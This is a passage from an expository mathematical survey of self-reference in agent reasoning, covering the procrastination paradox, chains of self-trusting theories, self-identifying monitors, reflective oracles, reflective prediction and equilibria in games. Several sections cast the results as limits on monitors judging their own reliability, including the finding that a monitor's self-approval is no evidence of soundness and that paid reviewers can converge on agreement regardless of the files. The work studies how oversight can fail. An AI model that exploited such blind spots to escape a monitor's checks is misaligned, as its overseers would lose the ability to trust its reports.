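Letting an agent trust its own theory anyway can lead it to put off its goal forever. Fallenstein and Soares show this with an agent that wants a button pressed but does not care when. At each step it can press the button or do nothing, in which case it faces the same choice at the next step. It reasons that if it waits, its next version will either press the button or have a proof that the button will be pressed later. Either way the button gets pressed, so the agent concludes that it can wait. Every later version reasons the same way, so the button is never pressed.

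An agent that uses ZFC and does not assume its own soundness cannot complete this argument, so it cannot justify waiting and presses the button. The Löbian obstacle thus prevents the paradox, and a remedy for either problem must not bring back the other.

The paradox remains when an endless chain of theories replaces a single self-trusting theory. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had described a consistent infinite sequence of theories, each of which proves the next one sound. But in *The Procrastination Paradox*, Yudkowsky reports a theorem by Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong that theories in any such sequence extending Peano arithmetic have only nonstandard models, so their theorems cannot all be true of the ordinary whole numbers.

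The button example can be turned into a proof of this. Suppose a program can list the theories T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on, and give each theory an agent. By the diagonal lemma, we can specify that agent i presses the button exactly if Tᵢ does not prove that some later agent presses it. Tᵢ can then reason about the next agent:

- If agent i + 1 presses the button, some agent after i presses it.
- If it does not, Tᵢ₊₁ proves that a later agent does. Tᵢ proves that Tᵢ₊₁ is sound, so again some agent after i presses the button.

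So Tᵢ proves that some later agent presses the button. Since this holds for every i, no agent presses it, and every theory in the chain has proved something false.

These theories are also ω-inconsistent, like the truth theory FS. For each agent, T₀ can prove that the agent does not press the button, because the relevant proof can be checked in T₀. Yet T₀ also proves that some agent presses it. The chain is structured like Yablo's sequence, in which each sentence refers only to later ones.

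### An endless chain for limited goals

A weaker form of trust can continue forever without this problem. Fallenstein's *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent* presents joint work with Paul Christiano from a December 2013 workshop. Each theory in their sequence proves the next consistent, which is weaker than proving it sound but enough for some purposes.

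Those purposes involve Π₁ statements, which assert that every number passes a mechanical test. "This program never halts" is one, since it means that the program is still running after every number of steps. The negation of a Π₁ statement is Σ₁. Π₁ statements are much simpler than the Π¹₁ conditions that describe Kripke's grounded truths.

A consistent theory that extends Peano arithmetic proves only true Π₁ statements. If it proved a false one, some number would be a counterexample. The theory could also prove that this number is a counterexample, and so would contradict itself. This argument can be carried out in Peano arithmetic, so a theory that proves its successor consistent can also prove that all of its successor's Π₁ theorems are true.

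To build the sequence, let Tₙ be Peano arithmetic plus one axiom:

If n is not the code of a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, then Tₙ₊₁ is consistent.

If ZFC is consistent, no number codes such a proof. Peano arithmetic can prove this for any particular n, so each Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent. But Peano arithmetic cannot prove that this works for every n at once. If it could, a Löbian argument would show that T₀ is inconsistent.

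The odd condition about ZFC keeps the sequence consistent. Suppose ZFC were inconsistent, and let n be the smallest code of a contradiction. The axiom of Tₙ would then add nothing to Peano arithmetic. Tₙ₋₁ would add only that Peano arithmetic is consistent, Tₙ₋₂ would add that Tₙ₋₁ is consistent, and so on back to T₀. All these theories are consistent, and ZFC can prove this, so it proves that if ZFC is inconsistent, T₀ is consistent.

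Now suppose T₀ were inconsistent. ZFC could then prove that T₀ is inconsistent, and from this prove its own consistency, so by Gödel's theorem ZFC would be inconsistent. So if ZFC is consistent, T₀ is too. The later theories are then also consistent, because a contradiction in Tₙ₊₁ would give one in Tₙ.

The theories still get weaker, since Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent and Tₙ₊₁ cannot prove this itself. But Fallenstein notes that their proof-theoretic ordinals, a standard measure of mathematical strength, stop falling after finitely many steps, because they never increase along the sequence and cannot decrease forever.

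An agent can use this sequence for goals such as "do not destroy the world", provided a program can check whether the world has survived up to any given time. Fallenstein and Soares extend it to agents that add up utility over time, discounting later utility. To show that a rewrite is at least as good as the default, the agent has to prove that, for all times t and t′, the rewrite's utility up to t plus the most that could come afterwards is at least the default's utility up to t′. If the utilities and discount factors are computable rationals and the total of the discount factors is computable, each comparison is a finite calculation, so the claim is Π₁. "Someone will eventually press the button" is not a Π₁ goal, so an agent in this sequence cannot use the same method to justify waiting.

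### Bounded proofs, probabilities and weaker claims

T can prove its own soundness for proofs of limited length. For any particular number k, T proves "if A has a proof in T of at most k symbols, then A", because there are only finitely many proofs to check. If one of them proves A, then T proves A, and if none does, T can confirm that. Checking them all can take impossibly long, and the result does not cover a successor that searches for longer proofs. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026), which examines agents that adopt only verified changes to themselves, similarly argues that only limits on computation, such as bounded evaluation and a finite set of proposals, can close the gap that self-reference creates.

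Another approach drops the requirement of proof. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) draws on Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem does not apply to probabilistic reasoning. Its agents follow updateless decision theory, which evaluates choices by the expected utility they had before the agent observed anything. If utility depends only on an agent's outward behaviour, an agent that chooses its whole policy at once never strictly prefers to rewrite itself, because any policy that involves rewriting has a counterpart that behaves identically without it.

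Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying because a single choice of policy leaves no later decision to trust. They also consider agents that choose one action at a time, but the proof requires assuming that the agent does not get stuck in choices that are good individually but poor together. They call this a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" that the agent's own decisions are good. Using probabilities does not automatically remove the procrastination paradox. Fallenstein and Soares report that it arises in almost the same form in a probabilistic system by Christiano and colleagues.

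Dan Willard constructed weak arithmetics that prove their own consistency but cannot prove that multiplication always gives a result. Artemov (2019) argues that Gödel's second theorem concerns the formula Con(PA), not the consistency of Peano arithmetic itself. He proves that consistency as a scheme, with a separate case for each derivation, but combining the cases into one general theorem would again require a soundness claim.

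### Which truths a correct monitor can list

A monitor may be correct without being able to prove it, and one can then ask how many truths it can approve. Cantone, Omodeo and Savino, in *Recursive Self-Identification at the Σ1/Π1 Boundary*, a 2026 conference paper, consider a predicate K that accepts sentences of arithmetic. For a class Γ of sentences, they require three things:

- A program can list every sentence that K accepts.
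- Every sentence that K accepts is true.
- K accepts every true sentence in Γ.

Together, the three conditions are called recursive self-identification. The main theorem covers every class Γ of sentences whose members a program can recognise by their form. Some predicate K meets all three conditions exactly when a program can list the true sentences in Γ. If such a K exists, a program can list the sentences K accepts and discard those outside Γ, which leaves exactly the truths in Γ. Conversely, if a program can list the truths in Γ, K can accept exactly the sentences on that list.

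Σ₁ sentences, such as "At some step, this program produces a forbidden output", pass this test. A monitor can list all the true sentences of this kind by running every program a few more steps at a time and recording each forbidden output as it appears.

K misses at least one true Π₁ sentence. By the recursion theorem, there is a program w that searches K's list for the sentence "w never produces a forbidden output" and produces a forbidden output if the sentence appears there. If K accepted the sentence, w would make it false. So K does not accept it, w searches forever, and the sentence is true. Cantone and colleagues give the same argument with a sentence in place of w and show that the result is equivalent to Gödel's first incompleteness theorem. They do not claim to strengthen the classical results.

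"Self-identification" means that K's verdicts on Γ match the truths in Γ. Despite the name, K need not accept any claim about its own correctness. For example, if Γ contains only the sentence that Peano arithmetic is consistent, K can meet the definition by accepting that sentence.

Peano arithmetic is sound, as most mathematicians believe, and it proves every true Σ₁ sentence, so provability in it meets the three conditions for Σ₁. It can also prove that if a given program produces a forbidden output, then Peano arithmetic proves that it does. By Löb's theorem, however, it proves the converse, that if the output is provable then it occurs, only when it already proves that the output occurs.

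Fallenstein's argument about Π₁ statements adds a further contrast for an outsider who trusts only that a theory T extending Peano arithmetic is consistent:

| What T proves about a program | Does T prove every truth of this kind? | Does consistency guarantee that T is right? |
|---|---|---|
| It produces a forbidden output at some step | Yes | No |
| It never produces a forbidden output | No | Yes |

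Consistency does not guarantee that the first kind of verdict is correct. If we add the false axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent" to Peano arithmetic, the resulting theory is still consistent, by Gödel's second theorem. But it proves that a program searching for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic will eventually find and print one, which never happens. Someone who doubts such a verdict can ask for the step at which the output appears, then run the program that far.

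## Reflective oracles: answering questions about oneself at random

A monitor that approves only what it can prove never decides its own liar sentence. A reflective oracle answers every question, including the one about its own liar sentence, but answers some at random.

In computability theory, an oracle is an imaginary device that a program can consult in a single step, even about questions no program could answer on its own. A halting oracle, for example, reports whether any given ordinary program halts. Deciding whether programs that consult this oracle halt requires a stronger oracle, and the same is true at every level above, as in Tarski's hierarchy. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) describes a similar regress for ideal predictors, where each stronger deterministic oracle leaves the same gap one level up.

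Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) avoided this hierarchy in *Reflective Oracles* by letting the oracle randomise. They wanted to model game players who reason about each other, but their oracle is also a self-including monitor, since it answers questions about machines that consult it.

### Questions with a threshold

A probabilistic oracle machine is a program that can flip a coin with any rational probability of landing heads and can consult an oracle O, whose answers may also be random. The probability that such a machine M returns 1, written P(M = 1), depends on both its own coins and O.

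A query consists of a machine M and a threshold p, a rational number from 0 to 1. It asks, roughly, whether M returns 1 with probability greater than p. Suppose for now that M halts with probability 1 and always returns 0 or 1. The oracle is reflective if it meets two conditions for every such query:

- If P(M = 1) > p, then O(M, p) = 1 with certainty.
- If P(M = 1) < p, then O(M, p) = 0 with certainty.

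If P(M = 1) is exactly p, the oracle may return either answer or randomize between them. Each call uses fresh randomness, so a machine that makes the same query twice may get two different answers. To describe an oracle completely, we only need to give, for each query, the probability that it returns 1.

The two conditions ensure that every answer is true when read as a non-strict inequality. An answer of 1 means that P(M = 1) is at least p, since the oracle would certainly have answered 0 if the probability were lower. An answer of 0 means that P(M = 1) is at most p. When P(M = 1) equals p, both statements are true. For threshold questions, the oracle keeps scope, completeness and a slightly weakened form of correctness, but its answers are no longer fixed.

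Fallenstein's *Topological truth predicates* (2014) presented an early form of the idea, a function θ that takes two incompatible sentences. Its value is 0 if the first is true, 1 if the second is true, and anything from 0 to 1 if neither is. The sentences may refer to θ itself, as long as each one, when true, stays true under small enough changes to θ. "This value of θ is greater than 0.5" meets this requirement, but "this value of θ is exactly 0.5" does not. In a comment on the post, Christiano suggested using probabilistic machines instead of sentences, an approach he had discussed with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson in March 2013 and worked out with Jessica Taylor that April.

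### The liar, a biased coin and the truth-teller

By the recursion theorem, a machine can use its own code, so it can ask the oracle about itself. The liar machine asks about itself at threshold 0.5 and returns the opposite of the answer. Let x be the probability that the oracle answers 1. The machine returns 1 when the answer is 0, so P(M = 1) = 1 − x. There are three cases:

- If 1 − x is greater than 0.5, the oracle must always answer 1. Then x = 1 and 1 − x = 0, a contradiction.
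- If 1 − x is less than 0.5, the oracle must always answer 0. Then x = 0 and 1 − x = 1, also a contradiction.
- If 1 − x is exactly 0.5, then x = 0.5, and the oracle is free to answer at random.

Only the last case is possible, so every reflective oracle must answer this query by flipping a fair coin, as Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein note in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016). The machine still does the opposite of every answer it gets, but the query is about the machine's probability of returning 1, not its output on a particular run. Reversing the result of a fair coin flip leaves that probability at 1/2.

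Other machines force a biased coin. Suppose a machine asks about itself at threshold 0.3. It then returns 1 with probability 0.1 if the answer was 1, and with probability 0.9 if the answer was 0. This gives

P(M = 1) = 0.1x + 0.9(1 − x) = 0.9 − 0.8x.

If P(M = 1) were greater than 0.3, x would have to be 1, which would make P(M = 1) only 0.1. If it were less than 0.3, x would have to be 0, which would make P(M = 1) equal to 0.9. So P(M = 1) must be exactly 0.3. Solving 0.9 − 0.8x = 0.3 gives x = 0.75, so the oracle answers 1 three times out of four. Its answer is random only at that threshold. For the same machine, it always answers 1 at threshold 0.29 and always answers 0 at 0.31.

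The truth-teller machine asks the oracle whether its own probability of returning 1 is above 0.5, and returns the answer. P(M = 1) therefore equals x, the probability that the oracle answers 1. The oracle can consistently answer 1 every time or 0 every time, because the machine then always returns that same value. It can also answer by flipping a fair coin, because P(M = 1) is then exactly 0.5, where the oracle is allowed to randomize. The possible values of x are therefore 0, 0.5 and 1.

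Each of these values belongs to some reflective oracle. Fallenstein and colleagues proved that, for any set of queries, we can fix the answers to all other queries however we like and still find an oracle that is reflective on that set. If we fix only the truth-teller's answer to its own question, at any of its three values, the resulting oracle is reflective on every query.

So if a monitor approves itself whenever the oracle predicts that it probably will, its approval is no evidence that it is reliable. Another reflective oracle would have made the same monitor, with the same design and record, reject itself.

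All three machines follow the same pattern. Suppose a machine asks about itself at threshold p, then returns 1 with probability a after the answer 1 and with probability b after the answer 0. If neither a nor b equals p, the possibilities are:

| The machine's probabilities | Possible values of x | Example |
|---|---|---|
| a and b both above p | 1 | a = 0.9, b = 0.6, p = 0.5 |
| a and b both below p | 0 | a = 0.4, b = 0.1, p = 0.5 |
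| a below p, b above p | (b − p)/(b − a) | Liar machine |
| a above p, b below p | 0, 1 or (p − b)/(a − b) | Truth-teller machine |

Self-reference forces the oracle to randomise only in the third row, where either answer would push the machine to the side of the threshold that makes the answer false. In the first two rows the machine also consults the oracle about itself, but other factors in its decision are strong enough to settle the answer. So a monitor in the first row is still predictable, even if a favourable answer makes it slightly more likely to approve itself.

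### Why consistent answers always exist

The liar machine shows why randomness helps. Let x be the probability that the oracle answers 1 when asked about the machine. If x is below 0.5, the machine returns 1 more than half the time, so a reflective oracle would always have to answer 1. If x is above 0.5, it would always have to answer 0. At exactly 0.5, any probability of answering 1 is acceptable. The graph of acceptable probabilities against x is a horizontal line at height 1 that drops vertically to 0 at x = 0.5 and then continues horizontally. An oracle is consistent where this graph meets the diagonal, the line on which the acceptable probability equals x. They meet only at x = 0.5, so a deterministic oracle, which could use only x = 0 or x = 1, cannot be consistent.

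Kakutani's fixed-point theorem extends this reasoning to many dimensions. If a rule assigns a set of points to each point in a space, then some point belongs to its own assigned set if the following conditions hold. The space must be compact and convex, where convex means that it contains every weighted average of its points. Each assigned set must be non-empty, closed and convex, and the graph of the rule must contain all its limit points.

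Fallenstein and colleagues used an infinite-dimensional version of this theorem. In their proof, a point consists of two lists. One gives the probability that the oracle answers 1 to each query, and the other gives a supposed probability that each machine returns 1. The rule assigns to each point all the points that correctly describe it, in the following sense:

1. If a machine has halted, its new probability is 1 or 0, according to its output.
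2. If its next step is an ordinary calculation, its new probability is the old probability for the state it reaches.
3. If its next step is a coin flip or an oracle call, its new probability is the weighted average of the old probabilities for the two states that could follow.
4. The oracle's new answers meet the two reflection conditions for the old probabilities.

A point that correctly describes itself is a reflective oracle. The strict inequalities in the reflection conditions matter here because if a machine's probability is greater than p, any close enough approximation is also greater than p, so the required answer stays the same. If we also required the answer 1 when the probability equals p, a sequence of probabilities could approach p from below, with the answer 0 required at every step, and the required answer would change to 1 at the limit.

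Kripke's construction also ends in a fixed point, but it reaches the least one by adding verdicts in stages. Kakutani's theorem guarantees that a fixed point exists but doesn't give a way to find it, and no single reflective oracle is the natural choice.

For finite sets of queries, Fallenstein and colleagues gave a more elementary proof based on Nash equilibria, in which no player can do better by changing strategy alone. John Nash had proved that every finite game has such an equilibrium if players may randomise. Fallenstein and colleagues' proof requires that the machines in the set call the oracle only on queries from that set, and that none of them makes more than some fixed number of calls.

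Each query gets a main player, who chooses 0 or 1. Choosing 0 gives a payoff of p, and choosing 1 gives an average payoff equal to the probability that the machine returns 1. The player's choices therefore follow exactly the reflection conditions: the player chooses 1 if that probability is above p, chooses 0 if it is below p, and may mix the two only if it equals p.

A machine may make the query that its own main player answers, in which case the player's choice would affect its own payoff. To prevent this, each main player gets B copies, which answer the query when machines make it. Each copy plays against an auxiliary player. The copy scores a point when it matches the auxiliary player, and the auxiliary player scores a point when it matches the main player but the copy does not. If the copy chose 1 more often than the main player, the auxiliary player would do best by always choosing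 0, and the copy would then switch to 0. The same argument applies in reverse, so at equilibrium each copy chooses 1 exactly as often as its main player. For n queries, the game has n(2B + 1) players.

Suppose a machine M asks about itself twice at threshold 0.5 and returns 1 only if both answers are 0. With one query and two calls, its game has five players. The answers are independent, so P(M = 1) = (1 − x)². As with the liar, this must equal 0.5, so x is 1 − 1/√2, or about 0.293. The oracle must therefore answer 1 with an irrational probability, even though the machine and the threshold use only rational numbers.

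### Machines that may never halt

No program can identify all the machines that halt, so it is useful for an oracle to also answer questions about machines that may not halt. Fallenstein and colleagues defined such an oracle by changing the second reflection condition to require the answer 0 whenever the machine returns 0 with probability greater than 1 − p. For machines that are certain to halt and return 0 or 1, the new condition is equivalent to the old one.

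Suppose a machine returns 1 with probability 0.5, returns 0 with probability 0.2 and runs forever with probability 0.3. The oracle must answer 1 at thresholds below 0.5 and 0 at thresholds above 0.8. Neither condition applies between these values.

Leike and colleagues let the oracle randomise anywhere in this gap. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter definition, which gives each machine a single crossover value q. The oracle answers 1 at thresholds below q and 0 at thresholds above it, and can randomise only at q. In the example, q can be any number from 0.5 to 0.8. For machines with more than two possible outputs, each output has its own crossover value, and these values must add up to 1.

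A program can find q by binary search, since each answer halves the range in which q can lie. After 20 questions, the range is less than a millionth wide. The oracle thus answers as if the machine always halted, returning 1 with probability q and 0 with probability 1 − q, which divides the missing 0.3 between the two outputs. Wyeth and colleagues call this completing the machine.

For a machine that never halts, any q from 0 to 1 is acceptable, so two such machines can have different crossover values. Kripke's truth predicate leaves a sentence undefined when nothing settles it, whereas a reflective oracle still answers, and its answers look the same as any others.

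A simpler problem, which Aaronson named the consistent guessing problem, involves the same freedom. The LessWrong post *the consistent guessing problem is easier than the halting* examines it. The task is to guess the output of a program that either returns true or false or never halts. If the program returns an output, the guess must match it; otherwise, either guess is acceptable. As with halting, no program can always do this. A reflective oracle can, since a single question at threshold 0.5 gives an acceptable guess.

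The post proves that consistent guessing is strictly easier than the halting problem. No program can solve the halting problem with every consistent guesser it might be given. A guesser must be correct about programs that halt, but its answers need not show which programs run forever.

### A limit computable oracle

No program can compute a reflective oracle's answer probabilities to any desired accuracy. Suppose one could. Then we could build a machine T that estimates, to within 1/3, the probability that the oracle answers 1 about T at threshold 0.5. T returns 0 if the estimate is above 0.5 and 1 otherwise. T uses no randomness, so it either always returns 1 or always returns 0, and the oracle must always give the matching answer. The estimate is accurate enough to identify that answer, so T returns the opposite, which is a contradiction.

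The liar machine causes no contradiction because it receives only a random answer, while T would have access to the probability with which the oracle gives that answer. Randomising prevents contradictions only if the machines the oracle is asked about cannot compute those probabilities.

Leike and colleagues nevertheless proved that some reflective oracle is limit computable. A program can produce a sequence of guesses that converges to it, but no program can determine when the guesses are close enough to the final values. Their program lists all the queries and searches in stages. At stage k it has a guess for each of the first k queries, with every probability rounded to a multiple of 1/2ᵏ. It then does the following:

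1. It runs each machine in those queries for at most k steps, using the guesses for oracle calls, and adds up the probabilities of the outputs seen so far. It slightly reduces the probability of each oracle answer to allow for rounding, so the totals for a good guess never exceed the true probabilities.
2. It checks the guesses against these totals. For example, if a machine's total for output 1 is already above p, the guess for that query must be 1.
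3. If the guesses pass, it looks for a set of guesses for stage k + 1 that also passes. This set adds one query and changes each earlier guess by at most 1/2ᵏ⁺¹.
4. If there is no such set, it backtracks and tries a different guess at an earlier stage.

The search can always continue, because Kakutani's theorem guarantees that a reflective oracle exists. Rounding its probabilities gives guesses that pass at every stage, each extending the one before. Each stage has only finitely many possible guesses, so the program changes its guess for that stage only finitely often. The final guesses converge to a reflective oracle, though it may differ from the one in the existence proof. Wyeth and colleagues extended the result to oracles with a single crossover value and to machines with more than two outputs.

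It follows that reflective oracles are not halting oracles, in the sense that no single machine can solve the halting problem with every reflective oracle. Suppose some machine could, and give it the limit computable oracle. Whether a guess at one of this oracle's probabilities will ever change by more than 0.1 is a halting question, because a program can search for such a change and halt if it finds one. The machine could therefore tell when a guess was accurate enough and calculate the oracle's probabilities to within 1/3. We could then build T again and get the same contradiction.

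Some reflective oracles still contain the answers to the halting problem. If a machine receives a program's code and runs forever, whatever the code is, then every completion of the machine is acceptable, and Wyeth and colleagues show how to extend any of them to a full reflective oracle. One such oracle has q = 1 when the program halts and q = 0 when it does not. Other oracles encode harder problems in the same way, so not every reflective oracle is limit computable. But a commenter on the LessWrong post points out that some reflective oracles are "low", meaning that determining which programs halt when they consult such an oracle is no harder than the ordinary halting problem.

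### What the oracle can report about itself

We can ask the oracle about its own verdicts by using a machine A that puts a fixed query to the oracle and returns the answer. The probability that A returns 1 is then the probability that the oracle answers 1 to that query. If the oracle always answers 1 to the query, it also always answers 1 when asked whether A returns 1 with probability greater than p, for any threshold p below 1. A reflective oracle can therefore confirm its ordinary verdicts without a second oracle above it.

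A reflective oracle's answers can also show that it answers a query at random. Suppose machine A makes the liar machine's query and returns the oracle's answer. A returns 1 with probability 0.5, so the oracle always answers 1 about A at threshold 0.49 and 0 at threshold 0.51. These answers mean that the probability is between 0.49 and 0.51, so the oracle's answer to the liar machine's query must be random. Kripke's truth predicate, by contrast, cannot be used to state that it gives no verdict on the liar.

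Claims about exact probabilities are another matter. Suppose an oracle E always reported correctly whether a machine returns 1 with probability exactly 0.5. Let D be a machine that asks E this question about itself. D returns 1 if the answer is yes and flips a fair coin if it is no. If E answers yes with probability y, then D returns 1 with probability

y + (1 − y)/2 = (1 + y)/2.

This is exactly 0.5 only if y = 0. So if E never answers yes, it is wrong about D, and if it sometimes answers yes, those answers are wrong. Random answers do not help, because "exactly 0.5" and "not exactly 0.5" cannot both be true. The oracle can report its own probabilities to any desired precision, but it cannot in general confirm an exact value. For the same reason, it cannot always distinguish a certain verdict from an almost certain one.

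The soundness claim is harder to defend. Let S be a machine that searches for a clash in the oracle's answers, such as an answer of 1 at threshold 0.6 and an answer of 0 at threshold 0.4 about the same machine. S returns 0 if it finds a clash and otherwise keeps searching. A reflective oracle with single crossover values never produces a clash, so S never halts, and any crossover value for S is acceptable. Some of these oracles give answers implying that S will never return 0, and therefore that the oracle is consistent. Others imply that S will return 0, although their answers are just as consistent. The favourable answer is therefore no more evidence of soundness than the truth-teller's approval of itself.

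Only an answer of 0 from the oracle can show whether a program halts. Suppose a machine runs an ordinary program and returns 1 if the program halts. If the oracle answers 0 about this machine at threshold 0.5, the program never halts, because the oracle must answer 1 when the program halts. But it may also answer 1 when the program runs forever, so that answer leaves the question open. The oracle may therefore identify some programs that run forever, but the reflection conditions do not require it to identify any.

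## Predicting a population that includes the predictor

A predictor sees all the earlier items in a sequence and gives a probability for the next one. Suppose the sequence records a monitor's successive verdicts as bits, with 1 for "approve" and 0 for "reject". If the monitor makes the forecasts itself, or if the parties it judges react to them, the predictor is part of the population it predicts. For ordinary programs, this leads to a hierarchy much like Tarski's, in which the best predictor for a class of processes lies outside that class. A reflective oracle allows the best predictor to belong to the class it predicts.

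### The hierarchy of predictors

Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction, starts from a class of hypotheses, each of which assigns a probability to every finite string. It gives each hypothesis ν a positive weight w, larger for hypotheses with shorter descriptions, and predicts with the weighted mixture ξ. For every string σ,

ξ(σ) ≥ w · ν(σ).

When this holds for some positive constant w, ξ dominates ν, and ξ's total log loss over any string, however long, exceeds ν's by at most log₂(1/w). The log loss of a forecast is log₂(1/p), where p is the probability it gave to the bit that came next. For example, a hypothesis with weight 1/1024 can beat the mixture by at most 10 bits in total.

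No computable predictor dominates the class of all computable hypotheses, which is the natural class to use. Given any computable predictor, a program can estimate to within 0.1 the probability the predictor assigns to the next bit being 1, then output 0 if the estimate is above 0.5 and 1 otherwise. The predictor never assigns the actual bit a probability above 0.6, so it assigns the first n bits a probability of at most 0.6ⁿ. The hypothesis that describes the program assigns them probability 1, so dominance would require a positive constant w that is at most 0.6ⁿ for every n, and none exists because 0.6ⁿ tends to 0.

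Solomonoff induction therefore uses a larger class, which includes hypotheses whose probabilities a program can only approximate from below and which may add up to less than 1. This class has a dominant member, but as Kusum explains, that member's forecasts are in general only limit computable. Giving programs a deterministic oracle A does not solve the problem, because programs that use A cannot compute the forecasts of the dominant predictor for hypotheses that use A. Programs with a stronger oracle, which solves the halting problem for programs that use A, can compute them. But hypotheses that use the stronger oracle form a still larger class, and the same problem recurs for that class.

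### Closing the class

The hypotheses are now all probabilistic machines that read a string, may consult a fixed reflective oracle O, and output a next bit. The oracle completes the forecasts of machines that never halt, so a program can list the whole class by listing the machines, without checking which ones halt.

Wyeth and colleagues construct a machine Q whose completion dominates this class. The difficulty is that a mixture's forecast is a ratio, with the total probability of the history so far in the denominator. If a program can only approximate that total from below, it cannot approximate the ratio from below. Q gets around this by using its own code, which the recursion theorem supplies. Let ζ be the completion of Q. After a history h, Q outputs the bit a with probability

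(Σ w · ν(ha)) / ζ(h),

where the sum is over all the hypotheses ν and ha is the history followed by a. To find ζ(h), Q asks the oracle about its own forecasts for shorter histories. It never simulates itself, so it does not get into a loop. Completion can only add probability, so ζ's forecast for a is at least this ratio. Multiplying by ζ(h) gives ζ(ha) ≥ Σ w · ν(ha), so ζ dominates every hypothesis in the class. Since ζ is the completion of a machine in the list, it is one of those hypotheses.

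The program that defeated every computable predictor has a counterpart here in D, a machine that queries the oracle on whether ζ's probability for a 1 is above 0.5, then outputs the opposite of the answer. Whenever ζ's forecast is not exactly 0.5, D's output is certain and ζ has given it a probability below 0.5, so ζ's log loss exceeds D's by more than one bit. When the forecast is exactly 0.5, ζ's expected loss is no less than D's. If D has weight 1/1024, dominance caps the expected total difference at 10 bits, so the expected number of forecasts other than exactly 0.5 is at most 10. After that, the oracle can answer D at random, and D's output approaches a fair coin flip, as ζ predicts.

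A rival could also take the predictor's forecasts and correct some of them. Kusum proves that this rival is already in the class, because any hypothesis that a program can compute from a member's forecasts is itself a member. Conversely, the forecasts of a suitably chosen dominant predictor are enough to compute every hypothesis in the class. Kusum builds this predictor by storing the other hypotheses' forecasts in its own forecasts after the histories 0, 10, 110, 1110 and so on. Any infinite string begins with at most one of these histories, so the change affects at most one forecast on that string and adds at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, to the predictor's loss. Whether the original predictor already had this property is an open question.

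### Partial rules and calibration

A monitor may know a rule for some events and nothing about the rest. Suppose every even bit repeats the bit before it, while the odd bits can be anything. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane showed in 2011 that the ordinary Solomonoff predictor can fail to learn this rule. They used the predictor's own forecasts to choose the odd bits so that its probability for the correct even bit is clearly below 1 infinitely often.

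The reflective predictor learns every such rule that is computable. Kusum's proof compares it with a hypothesis that follows the rule where it applies and copies the predictor everywhere else. This hypothesis is computable from the predictor's forecasts, so the predictor dominates it. The two differ only on the bits that the rule covers, so the predictor's total log loss on those bits is at most K + C, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program for the rule and C is a constant that does not depend on the rule. If K + C is 100, the predictor can give the correct value a probability of 0.5 or less on at most 100 of the bits that the rule covers, whatever determines the other bits.

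A rule can also give a range, such as "the probability of approval is between 0.2 and 0.3". The comparison hypothesis then moves each forecast to the nearest point in the range. Let dₜ be the distance from the predictor's forecast at step t to the range. For every process that obeys the rule, the expected total of the squared distances satisfies

2 · E[Σ dₜ²] ≤ (K + C) · ln 2.

If K + C is 100, the expected number of forecasts that miss the range by more than 0.1 is at most 3,466. Kusum does not give a value for C, so these figures only illustrate the kind of guarantee the theorem provides.

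Kusum also proves a form of calibration, the property that events given a 70 per cent chance happen about 70 per cent of the time. The result applies to any computable weighting that depends only on the forecast, such as one that gives full weight to forecasts between 0.65 and 0.75 and falls gradually to zero outside that range. If the total weight grows without limit, the weighted average difference between outcomes and forecasts tends to zero on every string. Otherwise, a gambler could multiply their money without limit by betting against the forecasts. Dominance rules this out because the gambler's strategy corresponds to a hypothesis in the class, which limits its gains. Logical induction, a method for forecasting mathematical facts, has related properties.

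Calibrated forecasts can be uninformative. Suppose an opponent sees each forecast and outputs 0 if the probability of a 1 is above 0.5, and 1 otherwise. A 1 never follows a forecast of 0.6 or more, so by Kusum's theorem there can be only finitely many such forecasts. The same argument applies to any margin above or below 0.5, so the forecasts converge to 0.5. They are calibrated but no more informative than a coin flip, even though each one determines the next bit. The theorem also assumes that each outcome becomes known before the next forecast, so it does not cover verdicts whose correctness nobody ever finds out.

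### Players who share an oracle

In a game, each player needs to predict others who are predicting that player in turn. Fallenstein and colleagues show how players who share a reflective oracle can do this in a single round. Suppose each player chooses between actions 1 and 0, and utilities lie between 0 and 1. For each player they define a machine that returns 1 with probability

(u(1) − u(0) + 1) / 2,

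where u(1) and u(0) are the player's expected utilities from the two actions, given how the others play. The player asks the oracle whether this probability is above 0.5 and takes the action it answers, which can be random only if the two actions are equally good.

The players' choices form a Nash equilibrium exactly when the oracle is reflective on these queries. Three games illustrate this. In each, the players choose action 1 with probabilities s₁ and s₂. In matching pennies, the first player wins if the choices match and the second wins if they differ. In the agreement game, both players win if their choices match. In the prisoner's dilemma, action 1 is cooperation. A player gets 1 for defecting against a cooperator, 2/3 for mutual cooperation, 1/3 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating with a defector.

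| Game | First player's machine returns 1 with probability | Second player's machine returns 1 with probability | Possible values of (s₁, s₂) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching pennies | s₂ | 1 − s₁ | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Agreement game | s₂ | s₁ | (0, 0), (0.5, 0.5), (1, 1) |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1/3 | 1/3 | (0, 0) |

Matching pennies works like a liar machine split between two players, and the agreement game works like a truth-teller split the same way. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that every equilibrium of such a game has a reflective oracle that selects it. So if two reviewers each get paid only when their verdicts match, one oracle makes both approve every file and another makes both reject every file. The reviewers predict each other perfectly in both cases, but the files don't affect which case occurs.

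### The grain of truth problem

Those players already know each other's programs. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who start with only beliefs about each other and learn over infinitely many rounds of the same game. They showed that play approaches an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which no one could gain more than a small amount by changing strategy, if two conditions hold. Each player must always act optimally given their beliefs, and those beliefs must give some positive probability, a "grain of truth", to the strategies the others actually use.

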